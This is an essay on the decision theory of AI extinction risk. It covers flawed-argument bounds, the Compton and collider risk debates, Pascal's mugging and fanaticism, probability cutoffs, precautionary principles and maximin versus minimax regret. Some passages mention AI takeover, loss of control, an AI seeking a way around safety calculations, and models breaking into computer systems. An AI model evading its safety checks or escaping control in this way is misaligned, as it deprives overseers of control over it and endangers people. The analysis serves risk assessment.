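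The simple average makes sense if you think one of the experts understands the problem and the other doesn't, and you can't tell which. The odds method makes more sense if both understand the problem roughly correctly but have made errors in estimating its parts. The dispute about AI looks more like the first case, because people disagree about whether capable AI systems will pursue dangerous goals at all.

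On that view, confidence in a very low figure is hard to justify. Keeping the weighted average below 1% requires giving an expert who says 50% less than 2% of the weight. Some people think the worried experts deserve that little, but they need a stronger reason than the fact that experts disagree.

Averaging experts' estimates doesn't produce knowledge. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the average is 25.5%, which neither believes. Adding a thousand more experts who have read the same books would make the average look more solid without adding much evidence. A group's median doesn't settle the matter either. If six experts say 0.1% and four say 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 20%.

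### Why a tiny estimate is hard to earn

A sceptic might hope to escape all this with an argument that the risk is minute. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much such an argument has to do. If a report calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that figure holds only if the report's reasoning is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

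P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The report gives only P(*X* given *A*), which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The second term of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

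However small the calculated risk, the total risk cannot fall below the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster if a flaw exists. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would create a dangerous black hole. With the same chances of a flaw and of a resulting disaster, the total risk would still be one in a million.

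The rate of flawed scientific arguments may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make such mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

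An unknown flaw in the argument for a figure like 10% could mean the true risk is higher or lower, but almost any correction to one in a billion is upwards. Very high estimates tend to fall once the chance of a flaw is included. If someone's argument for a 90% risk has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk is 73%.

A second objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be quite certain that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two chances cancel. They also apply this reasoning to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in ten million.

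For AI, this applies mostly to people who reject premise 2 of the argument against building it. Suppose you have a persuasive argument that AI will never want to harm anyone, and you allow a 10% chance that it is wrong. If the risk of extinction would then be 10%, the total risk is at least 1%. You could reasonably dispute both figures. But if you keep the 10% risk, you would have to be 99.999% sure of your argument to lower that minimum to one in a million, and few arguments about the goals of future machines justify that much confidence.

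### Three in a million

Physicists have twice had to judge whether an experiment might destroy the world, first when the Manhattan Project considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. For the reaction to spread, each new layer would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. The project's 1946 report concluded that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature.

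In a 1959 magazine article, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that the physicist Arthur Compton had told her he would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were above "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Writers often report this as Compton having calculated the odds of catastrophe as three in a million. Some later accounts, including an addendum to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, change the figure to one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

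Compton's number for the chance of igniting the atmosphere probably did not come from a calculation. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the physicists' report contains no probability, nor anything from which one could be derived. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, about the number. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities.

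Compton never publicly corrected Buck, as far as Kent knows, so he probably did say it. If so, Compton, a leader of the project, thought a three-in-a-million risk of ending the world was about the most he could accept, even to build the bomb before the Nazis did. The story is therefore better evidence of how much risk he would tolerate than of how much risk there was.

### The colliders

By 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert any matter it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Theory suggested that dangerous strangelets do not exist. Two groups of physicists also cited observational evidence that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group calculated that ten years of experiments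 carried at most a two-in-100-million chance of quickly destroying the planet, and called this a "safe and stringent" bound.

Kent disagreed. With six billion people alive, a risk of that size means an average of 120 deaths, and he was sure no government would authorise a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. The same group said its bound made the collider safe to run for 500 million years, but a bound of two chances in a billion per year allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth within that time.

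The other group's first paper said that bounds as weak as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew such remarks after Kent complained, but they had already helped win approval for the experiments. Kent knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again based on the revised paper.

Kent did not think the collider was dangerous. A bound is the largest risk consistent with the evidence, and the true risk could be zero, as current theory suggests. He objected that physicists had decided for everyone what counted as safe, without comparing their bounds with the limits already in force for other hazards. British rules on nuclear waste limited the risk of killing about five people to one in a million per year. Kent calculated that a limit in line with these rules for killing everyone would be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

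The argument also had a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in one of the original analyses. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%.

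The safety study for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva did better because it used several lines of reasoning. Several theories predict that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones on Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The study's conclusion is wrong only if all three arguments fail, which is much less likely than any one of them failing. Ord and colleagues admired this approach but still wanted more analysis before the collider was switched on.

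### A Compton figure for AI

In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to make a calculation like the one attributed to Compton before they release all-powerful systems. He calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). dev.ua reports that he and three of his MIT students proposed calling the figure the "Compton constant", which PC Gamer describes as a required calculation of whether an advanced AI might escape human control.

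The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate, because Compton seems to have had no calculation. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks. Physicists bounding their risks knew exactly which disaster they had to rule out, had well-tested equations for it, and could make pessimistic assumptions about quantities they hadn't measured. Cosmic rays had also been producing collisions similar to those in the collider experiments since long before humans existed. And an advanced AI, unlike nitrogen, might look for a way around the safety calculation.

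AI developers can't list every way in which a superintelligence might cause a disaster, and they have no accepted theory of which goals training will produce. The closest thing to a natural experiment is the arrival of humans among less intelligent species, and many of those species died out. A company's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would therefore depend mostly on judgements about how likely its oversight is to work, and a small error in those judgements could change the estimate a hundredfold.

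Tegmark's proposal could still be worthwhile, because a company that had to publish a figure would also have to publish its assumptions, and outsiders could look for omissions like the lithium-7 reactions left out of the Castle Bravo yield prediction. They would need to check carefully, because the company would be estimating the danger of its own product. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to take part in the debate about its risks, and wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone did the calculation. Otherwise, a company that calculated a 1% chance of losing control could announce that 1% was low enough.

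## Expected value and small probabilities of enormous loss

One way to judge whether a risk is low enough is to multiply its probability by the number of people who would die. Häggström does this for a one-in-a-million chance that GPT-5 kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

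The 8,000 is an expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The release would almost certainly kill nobody, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. If it instead gave each person a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 8,000 people would almost certainly die. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but only the first could end humanity.

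One can account for that difference by also counting the people who would never be born. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. When Häggström uses that number in the same calculation, a one-in-a-million risk gives an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

Häggström distrusts this step. Some of Bostrom's other estimates, which allow for space settlement and digital minds, are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström reckons that even crossing a street carries a greater risk than that, so taking these sums literally would rule out almost all everyday activity. He also thinks the argument doesn't need future people, since AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. He gives the figure of 8,000 serious weight, but he won't call the release wrong on that basis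 alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to paradoxes.

### The mugger and the devil

The best-known of these paradoxes is Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom developed from informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a stranger asks Pascal for a little money and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal is almost sure that the stranger is lying. But if he allows even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the story is true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, and he should pay. If his doubts are stronger, the stranger can promise more days.

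Pascal can't easily avoid the problem by assigning the stranger's story a probability of zero. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so he would have to keep disbelieving the stranger even after visiting the Seventh Dimension.

Kosonen also describes a mugging that involves extinction. A man in a pub says that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that makes his favourite ale is also developing vaccines, but will lose its electricity unless it earns another £2, and he has left his wallet at home. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is right, and 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, buying him a pint saves 10,000 lives on average.

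An obvious response is to stop using expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this does not remove the problem. They imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of only 99.9%. That seems an excellent trade. The devil then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on:

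| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 2,302 | 10²³⁰² | 10% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so the eleventh looks just as good as the tenth. Yet someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. *Expected Value Fanaticism* points out that they could have stopped after ten trades with a 99% chance of ten billion years.

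Any theory of which gambles are better must be reckless, be timid, or reject transitivity. A reckless theory ranks the last ticket above the first. More generally, it implies that any certain good, however great, is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough good, which other philosophers call fanaticism. A timid theory implies that at some point in the chain the trades stop being improvements, because no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. A theory that rejects transitivity denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Every trade could then be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first, so the devil could charge a penny for each trade, sell back the original ticket at the end, and start again.

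The chain has a counterpart in AI. Suppose every new model made humanity's future ten times better but carried a 0.1% risk of extinction. A developer who judged each model separately would release them all, however high the total risk rose. A 1% limit on the total risk would allow ten of these models and forbid the eleventh, no matter how much good it would do. The limit expresses a timid view if the reason for it is that crossing it always makes the prospect worse.

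However, someone can defend a fixed limit without being timid. Beckstead and Thomas's argument is about which prospects are better, but people may think it wrong to impose a risk on others even when the gamble is a good one. A fixed limit may also work better in practice, because a company can always claim that its next model is worth a little more risk.

### Accepting fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that the reckless option is the least bad. Its example is a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Under fanaticism, funding the research is better even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

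Wilkinson admits this seems absurd to him too, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a one-in-100 chance of being false as when it had a one-in-a-million chance.

He also argues that the alternatives are worse, because people who reject fanaticism must accept at least one of two odd consequences. The first is that their choices may change when all the stakes grow in proportion. For example, they would give up one life for a small chance of saving a billion but refuse to give up a million lives for the same chance of saving a million billion. The second is that there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, where a trivial benefit at the higher probability is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

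The strongest objection to fanaticism concerns infinity. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than any certain good, the same chance of an infinite life must be too. A fanatic would therefore sacrifice any finite good for the slightest chance of an infinite one. In decisions about AI, a fanatic would care about extinction only so far as it changed the chances of infinitely good or bad futures. Extinction might rule out an infinitely good future, but AI might also be the only way to reach one. A fanatic who thought AI slightly raised the chance of an infinitely good future would have to build it even if it would probably kill everyone, so fanaticism isn't a reliable argument for stopping AI.

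### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death while waiting for rewards that almost certainly won't come.

The difficulty is choosing the cut-off. Kosonen lists three proposals:

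- The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 in the eighteenth century. It was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore.
- His contemporary Condorcet preferred one in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chances of dying within a day, which he thought would keep nobody awake.
- Monton uses about one in two quadrillion, since he is willing to ignore the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. He thinks that reasonable people can choose different cut-offs.

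A simple cut-off fails because anyone can divide a likely event into unlikely parts. Kosonen gives the example of extinction from an asteroid that hits between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. Almost any disaster described that precisely is improbable enough to ignore. A better version of the rule, called tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end. All the ways of going extinct are then grouped near the worst end, and they count if their combined probability is above the cut-off.

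Tail discounting still goes wrong when many people make separate decisions. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many operators each control a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them try, one will almost certainly succeed. But if every operator treats their own chance as zero, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. The same could happen with AI. If 10,000 decisions each carry an independent one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the total risk is about 1%, even though each individual risk is below Buffon's cut-off.

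Ignoring small probabilities may not prevent fanaticism. Under Monton's rule, a one-in-two-quadrillion gamble could still outweigh any certain good if the stakes were high enough, yet it hardly seems more sensible than a gamble slightly below the cut-off. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule leads either to similarly fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

### Putting a ceiling on value

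Another approach, which decision theorists call bounded utility, limits how much any outcome can count and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding happy lives always makes the world better, but by less and less, and the total value never passes a certain ceiling. Kosonen describes this as the orthodox view in decision theory, and some economists use it in their models of AI risk. If the ceiling is low enough, one can refuse the mugger, because at some point promising more happy days adds almost nothing to the value of the offer.

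The strongest objection is that the importance of human survival would depend on events that have nothing to do with humans. If distant galaxies were full of happy civilisations, the total value of the universe would already be near the ceiling, and losing humanity would barely lower it. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of very poor people could become trivial because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago, and the same seems true of saving everyone on Earth.

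A ceiling on value also makes people extremely cautious about gains. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which ten billion years of happy life is already close to the ceiling. Suppose a coin toss would give you either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery. You would have to refuse an offer to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ happy years if it also added one second of misery should you lose.

The table below shows the expected loss of lives under each approach, assuming that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives and that the chosen ceiling limits the counted loss to 100 billion.

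| Approach | One-in-a-billion risk | One-in-a-million risk | One-in-a-hundred risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fanaticism (expected value without limits) | 10 million | 10 billion | 100 trillion |
| Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off | 0 | 0 | 100 trillion |
| Monton's cut-off | 10 million | 10 billion | 100 trillion |
| Bounded utility | 100 | 100,000 | 1 billion |

For a one-in-a-million risk, the approaches give losses ranging from zero to ten billion lives. For a 1% risk, even the lowest figure is a billion. If only people now alive count, a 1% risk still means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War.

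Another response is to accept that no decision theory has to work in every case. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people may then set it aside without being irrational. This is sensible advice for Pascal's mugging, but it is less helpful for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, because someone still has to decide whether a loss of eight billion lives is large enough for the theory to fail.

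### When the expected loss is infinite

An expected value can be infinite even when every possible outcome is finite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds $1 to the expected winnings, and there are infinitely many prizes.

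Disasters can follow a similar pattern. Suppose a disaster that kills a million people has a 1% chance of happening, and each time the death toll grows tenfold, the probability falls only to a fifth of its previous value. The million-death disaster adds 10,000 deaths to the expected loss, the ten-million-death disaster adds 20,000, and each further step adds twice as much as the one before. If the sum stops at a billion deaths, the expected loss is 150,000. If it stops at 10¹⁶, the expected loss is about 20 million, and if it never stops, the expected loss is infinite. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed because the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly. In a thin-tailed distribution, the probability falls so fast that the largest disasters hardly affect the expected loss.

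The economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that people have too little data on extreme warming to know how quickly its probability falls as the warming becomes more extreme, and that this ignorance produces a fat tail. He also assumed, as many economic models do, that the harm from losing a little more consumption grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, the expected benefit of securing a little more consumption for the future is infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Economists can get a finite answer by capping the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap they choose.

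The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society should pay almost anything to remove the smallest chance of total ruin, which no society does. If either condition fails, the expected loss can be finite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. Nordhaus also stressed that people can learn about a slow disaster and change course.

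Nordhaus is right that the expected loss from AI is finite if only living people count, because a disaster can't kill more than eight billion of them. If future people also count and their number has no limit, the expected loss can again be infinite. His point about learning is less reassuring, since people might have no chance to change course after an AI takeover. But the case for worrying about AI hardly depends on extremely improbable disasters. If extinction has a probability of several per cent, the expected loss is already enormous.

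### Where the paradoxes apply

A 1% to 10% risk of extinction is too large to be a case of Pascal's mugging. Even 1% is a hundred times Buffon's cut-off and about 20 trillion times Monton's. Homeowners insure against fire even though the chance of one in any given year is well under 1%. Regulators guard against much smaller risks, and Britain's nuclear waste rules limit the yearly risk to one in a million.

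But people are not consistent about this. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and a survey in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He calls this clearly foolish. The regulators' behaviour is probably the better guide, since they set limits after deliberation and on behalf of other people.

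A sceptic could distrust estimates of AI risk, such as 10%, because they are largely guesswork, just as the mugger's story is suspicious because nothing supports it. That distrust is reasonable, but it doesn't make the risk tiny. Kosonen cites a deliberately conservative estimate of one in a thousand for an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and argues that nobody should ignore even that. If the probability really were one in a billion, the paradoxes would matter, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to count it at all. Ignoring probabilities altogether, for example by choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would not avoid the difficulty, because almost any action could conceivably end in catastrophe.

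The paradoxes matter more for individuals, because one person usually has only a tiny effect on a large risk. Kosonen considers a donor with $10,000, who could save about 2.5 lives by paying for malaria nets. She uses an estimate that the same money spent on AI safety would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by one in ten billion. If only people now alive count, that saves 0.8 lives on average, so the nets are the better choice. If 10¹⁶ future people count, it saves a million lives on average, and AI safety is far better. Buffon's cut-off treats such a small change in probability as zero, so under it the donation to AI safety saves nobody.

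Kosonen suggests that people who ignore tiny probabilities should ask whether everyone facing the same choice could together make a real difference. Donors to AI safety might well pass that test, as would the operators of the asteroid defences. But what one donor ought to do would then depend on how many other people face the same choice. The head of a leading AI company does not have this problem, because a single decision to release a dangerous model could account for much of the total risk.

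## Precaution when the probabilities are unknown

Expected value calculations need probabilities, but experts' estimates for an AI catastrophe range from under 1% to over 50%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't, and from ignorance, where people can't even list the possible outcomes.

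Uncertainty still describes advanced AI best of the three. People can name the broad outcomes, such as prosperity, loss of control and extinction, although nobody can list every way of reaching them. They also have some idea of the likelihoods, since putting the chance of extinction at one in a trillion would be as hard to defend as calling it nearly certain.

A rough estimate of the probability is often enough to make a decision. A taxi passenger should refuse to let the driver jump the bridge to save five minutes, whether the chance of a crash is 1% or 50%. With AI, the benefits could be so large that the right decision depends on which expert's estimate is correct. Someone who shares Aaronson's 2% limit would go ahead if the risk were 1% but not if it were 50%.

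### The best worst case

Maximin is a rule that needs no probabilities. It chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write *w*(*c*, *s*) for the value of choosing option *c* when *s* is the true state of the world. Maximin then chooses the *c* that gives

max over *c* of [min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*)]

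As a general rule this is far too cautious. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on the state of the world, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the option worth 7 or 6, even if the chance of getting the 5 is only 1%. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limited maximin to cases that meet certain conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
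- The people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.

He also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance, where the buyer pays a little to rule out a ruinous loss.

Advanced AI meets the condition that the probabilities be unknown about as well as anything does. Extinction is also plainly unacceptable, and even opponents like Yampolskiy and LeCun agree on that. Some people would stress the worst case even if the probabilities were known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from the view that worse outcomes deserve extra weight regardless. Someone who holds the second view would still want precaution if every expert agreed that the chance of extinction was 5%.

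The dispute is about whether there is little to gain from building more capable AI. Advanced AI might cure most diseases, though a model that only writes slightly better emails might offer little. Bostrom counts the deaths that would occur while people wait for advanced AI as a serious harm of delay.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky answers that "now or never" is a false choice. He says gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI could save many of the same patients, and he suggests preserving the brains of others until medicine can revive them. He grants that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence weren't going to kill them anyway.

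This answer supports a delay better than it supports a permanent ban. If it is right, people gain less by building now instead of later, but Yudkowsky thinks it would be a tragedy never to build smarter-than-human minds. The claim about killing the same people also assumes that building now would very probably be fatal, whereas someone who puts the risk at 5% expects a 95% chance that the patients will be cured.

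The economist Jonathan Aldred reads Gardiner's condition differently. On his reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, so the size of AI's benefits doesn't matter. AI then meets the condition easily, but this reading assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether a large enough benefit can justify some risk of extinction.

### Catastrophe and ruin

Maximin is only one way to make "better safe than sorry" precise. Under the version that governments adopted for the environment at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)* argues that AI's threat to humanity could, in theory, require precautionary regulation because the science is unsettled, and criticizes opponents of regulation for treating the same uncertainty as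 a reason to do nothing. But the Rio principle only rules out an excuse for inaction and doesn't specify what governments should do.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. For AI, these could range from better security at companies to a ban.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, demand much more. They argue that if an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. Their concern is ruin, meaning the total failure of a system. A gambler who loses all his money, unlike one who loses half, cannot keep playing to win it back, and extinction is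 ruin in this sense. To avoid paralysis, they confine their rule to particular domains and problems.

Their version would forbid advanced AI today, however large its benefits, because nobody is nearly certain that it is safe. Sunstein's version leaves more room to consider the drawbacks of each precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, doubts that any such principle captures what people mean by precaution. It instead describes a few practices in navigation, which it says nobody can rank from weak to strong.

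### When every option is dangerous

The standard objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls it "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both carry risks. One version of the principle, by the philosopher Martin Peterson, rules out every option that has any chance of an outcome below some limit. If extinction is below that limit, no option is left, since humanity could also die out without AI. Similarly, maximin ranks all options equally if extinction is the worst outcome of each.

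Häggström explains that Aaronson accepts a 2% risk from AI partly because many other things threaten humanity, and AI might protect people from them.

Defenders of precaution first reply that the feared harm must be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars all seem to accept this requirement, though they disagree about most of the subject. A threat of unknown probability can still be realistic if scientific arguments, such as an analogy or a precedent, support it. AI takeover meets this requirement better than the pub story about the brewery's vaccines, because companies are building AI agents to pursue goals and some models have already broken into real computer systems.

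Dominitz and Manski warn against both leaving out realistic possibilities through unfounded certainty and admitting so many that credible information no longer counts. *Dark Speculation (2025)* considers what happens if a regulator dramatically overestimates a catastrophe and delays AI because of it. Even a careful regulator would have to keep nuclear war and engineered pandemics on the list of realistic possibilities, so the requirement rules out fantasies but doesn't by itself end the paralysis.

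It therefore helps to compare the harms on each side. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a precautionary principle never recommend a measure that it would also forbid. For example, if enforcing a ban on AI made nuclear war likely, a principle that recommended the ban because of extinction risk might also have to reject it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert attributed to AI about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, assuming rapid AI progress. Everything else accounts for only a third, so on these figures AI adds more risk than it could remove. The comparison is rough, because that third may already reflect AI's help in reducing other risks. It also relies on rough probabilities, which maximin is meant to avoid.

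Another reply is to prefer choices that people can reverse. This favors delay over a risk of extinction, because governments can end a delay whenever they like. Sunstein has a separate principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators who don't know how large or likely a harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell later at a set price, and people pay for it because they may learn something before they have to decide. A pause on AI could be such an option, and so could a system for stopping dangerous training runs, if governments set it up before they needed it.

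### Three rules, three answers

Suppose extinction is worth 0, life without advanced AI is worth 40, getting AI's full benefits after a delay is worth 90, and getting them now is worth 100. Nobody knows whether advanced AI is already safe to build, will become safe during the delay, or will never be safe. The expected values in the last column assume probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% for these three cases.

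| Option | Safe now | Safe only after a delay | Never safe | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Delay, then build | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 85.5 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Never building is the maximin choice because its worst outcome, 40, is better than the worst outcome of any other option. Building now has the highest expected value, despite a 10% chance of extinction.

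Minimax regret chooses the delay. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its value and that of the best option in that state, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

min over *c* of {max over *s* of [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)]}

Here *d* ranges over all the options. The largest regret from building now is 90, because people might discover too late that waiting would have made AI safe. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic. Unlike maximin, it counts the benefits people miss by being cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin as a principle of precaution because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case.

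Small changes in the assumptions can change these answers. If the probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, the expected value falls to 80 for building now and to 81 for the delay, so the delay is better. If life without advanced AI is worth more than 50, never building is also the best option under minimax regret. This is a numerical example of Gardiner's condition about gains, because the better life is without AI, the less there is to gain from building it. Maximin is much less sensitive, and never building would be the best option under it even if life without AI were worth only 1.

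*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined (2026)* notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two agree only in special cases. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory doesn't single out any of the three rules as the most intelligent. But nearly all researchers agree on rejecting a dominated option, which is never better than a particular alternative and sometimes worse.

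That matters if people can learn during the delay. In the table, they build AI when the delay ends, regardless of what they have learned. If they could instead find out whether AI was safe and build it only if it was, the delay would be worth 90, 90 and 40 in the three cases, and would dominate never building. The chance to learn would raise the delay's expected value by two points, from 85.5 to 87.5.

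But this assumes that people can tell whether AI has become safe. If they might wrongly conclude that it has, the worst outcome of delaying is once again extinction, and maximin again favors never building. And if Irving is right that the basic debates won't be resolved in time, people will learn less by waiting than the example assumes.

Waiting also helps only if people use the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company during the final 18 months of full-speed development, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. The model's figures, including a 75% chance of permanently losing control at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan asks whether a regulator could cap that risk at about 1% a month without delaying development by more than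 a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

Staying under the cap would require safety research to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows, with all the company's computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were half as productive, even all 30 months would not be enough. Nobody has measured how productive it really is. A pause also removes only the danger of moving to stronger models and leaves people exposed to the ones already in use.

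Companies and regulators may have to commit before they know the probabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division of computing power between customers, safety research and work on stronger models. In the cases tested, committing early loses little unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. This exception is important because some real safety research has this effect.

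### Who has to prove what

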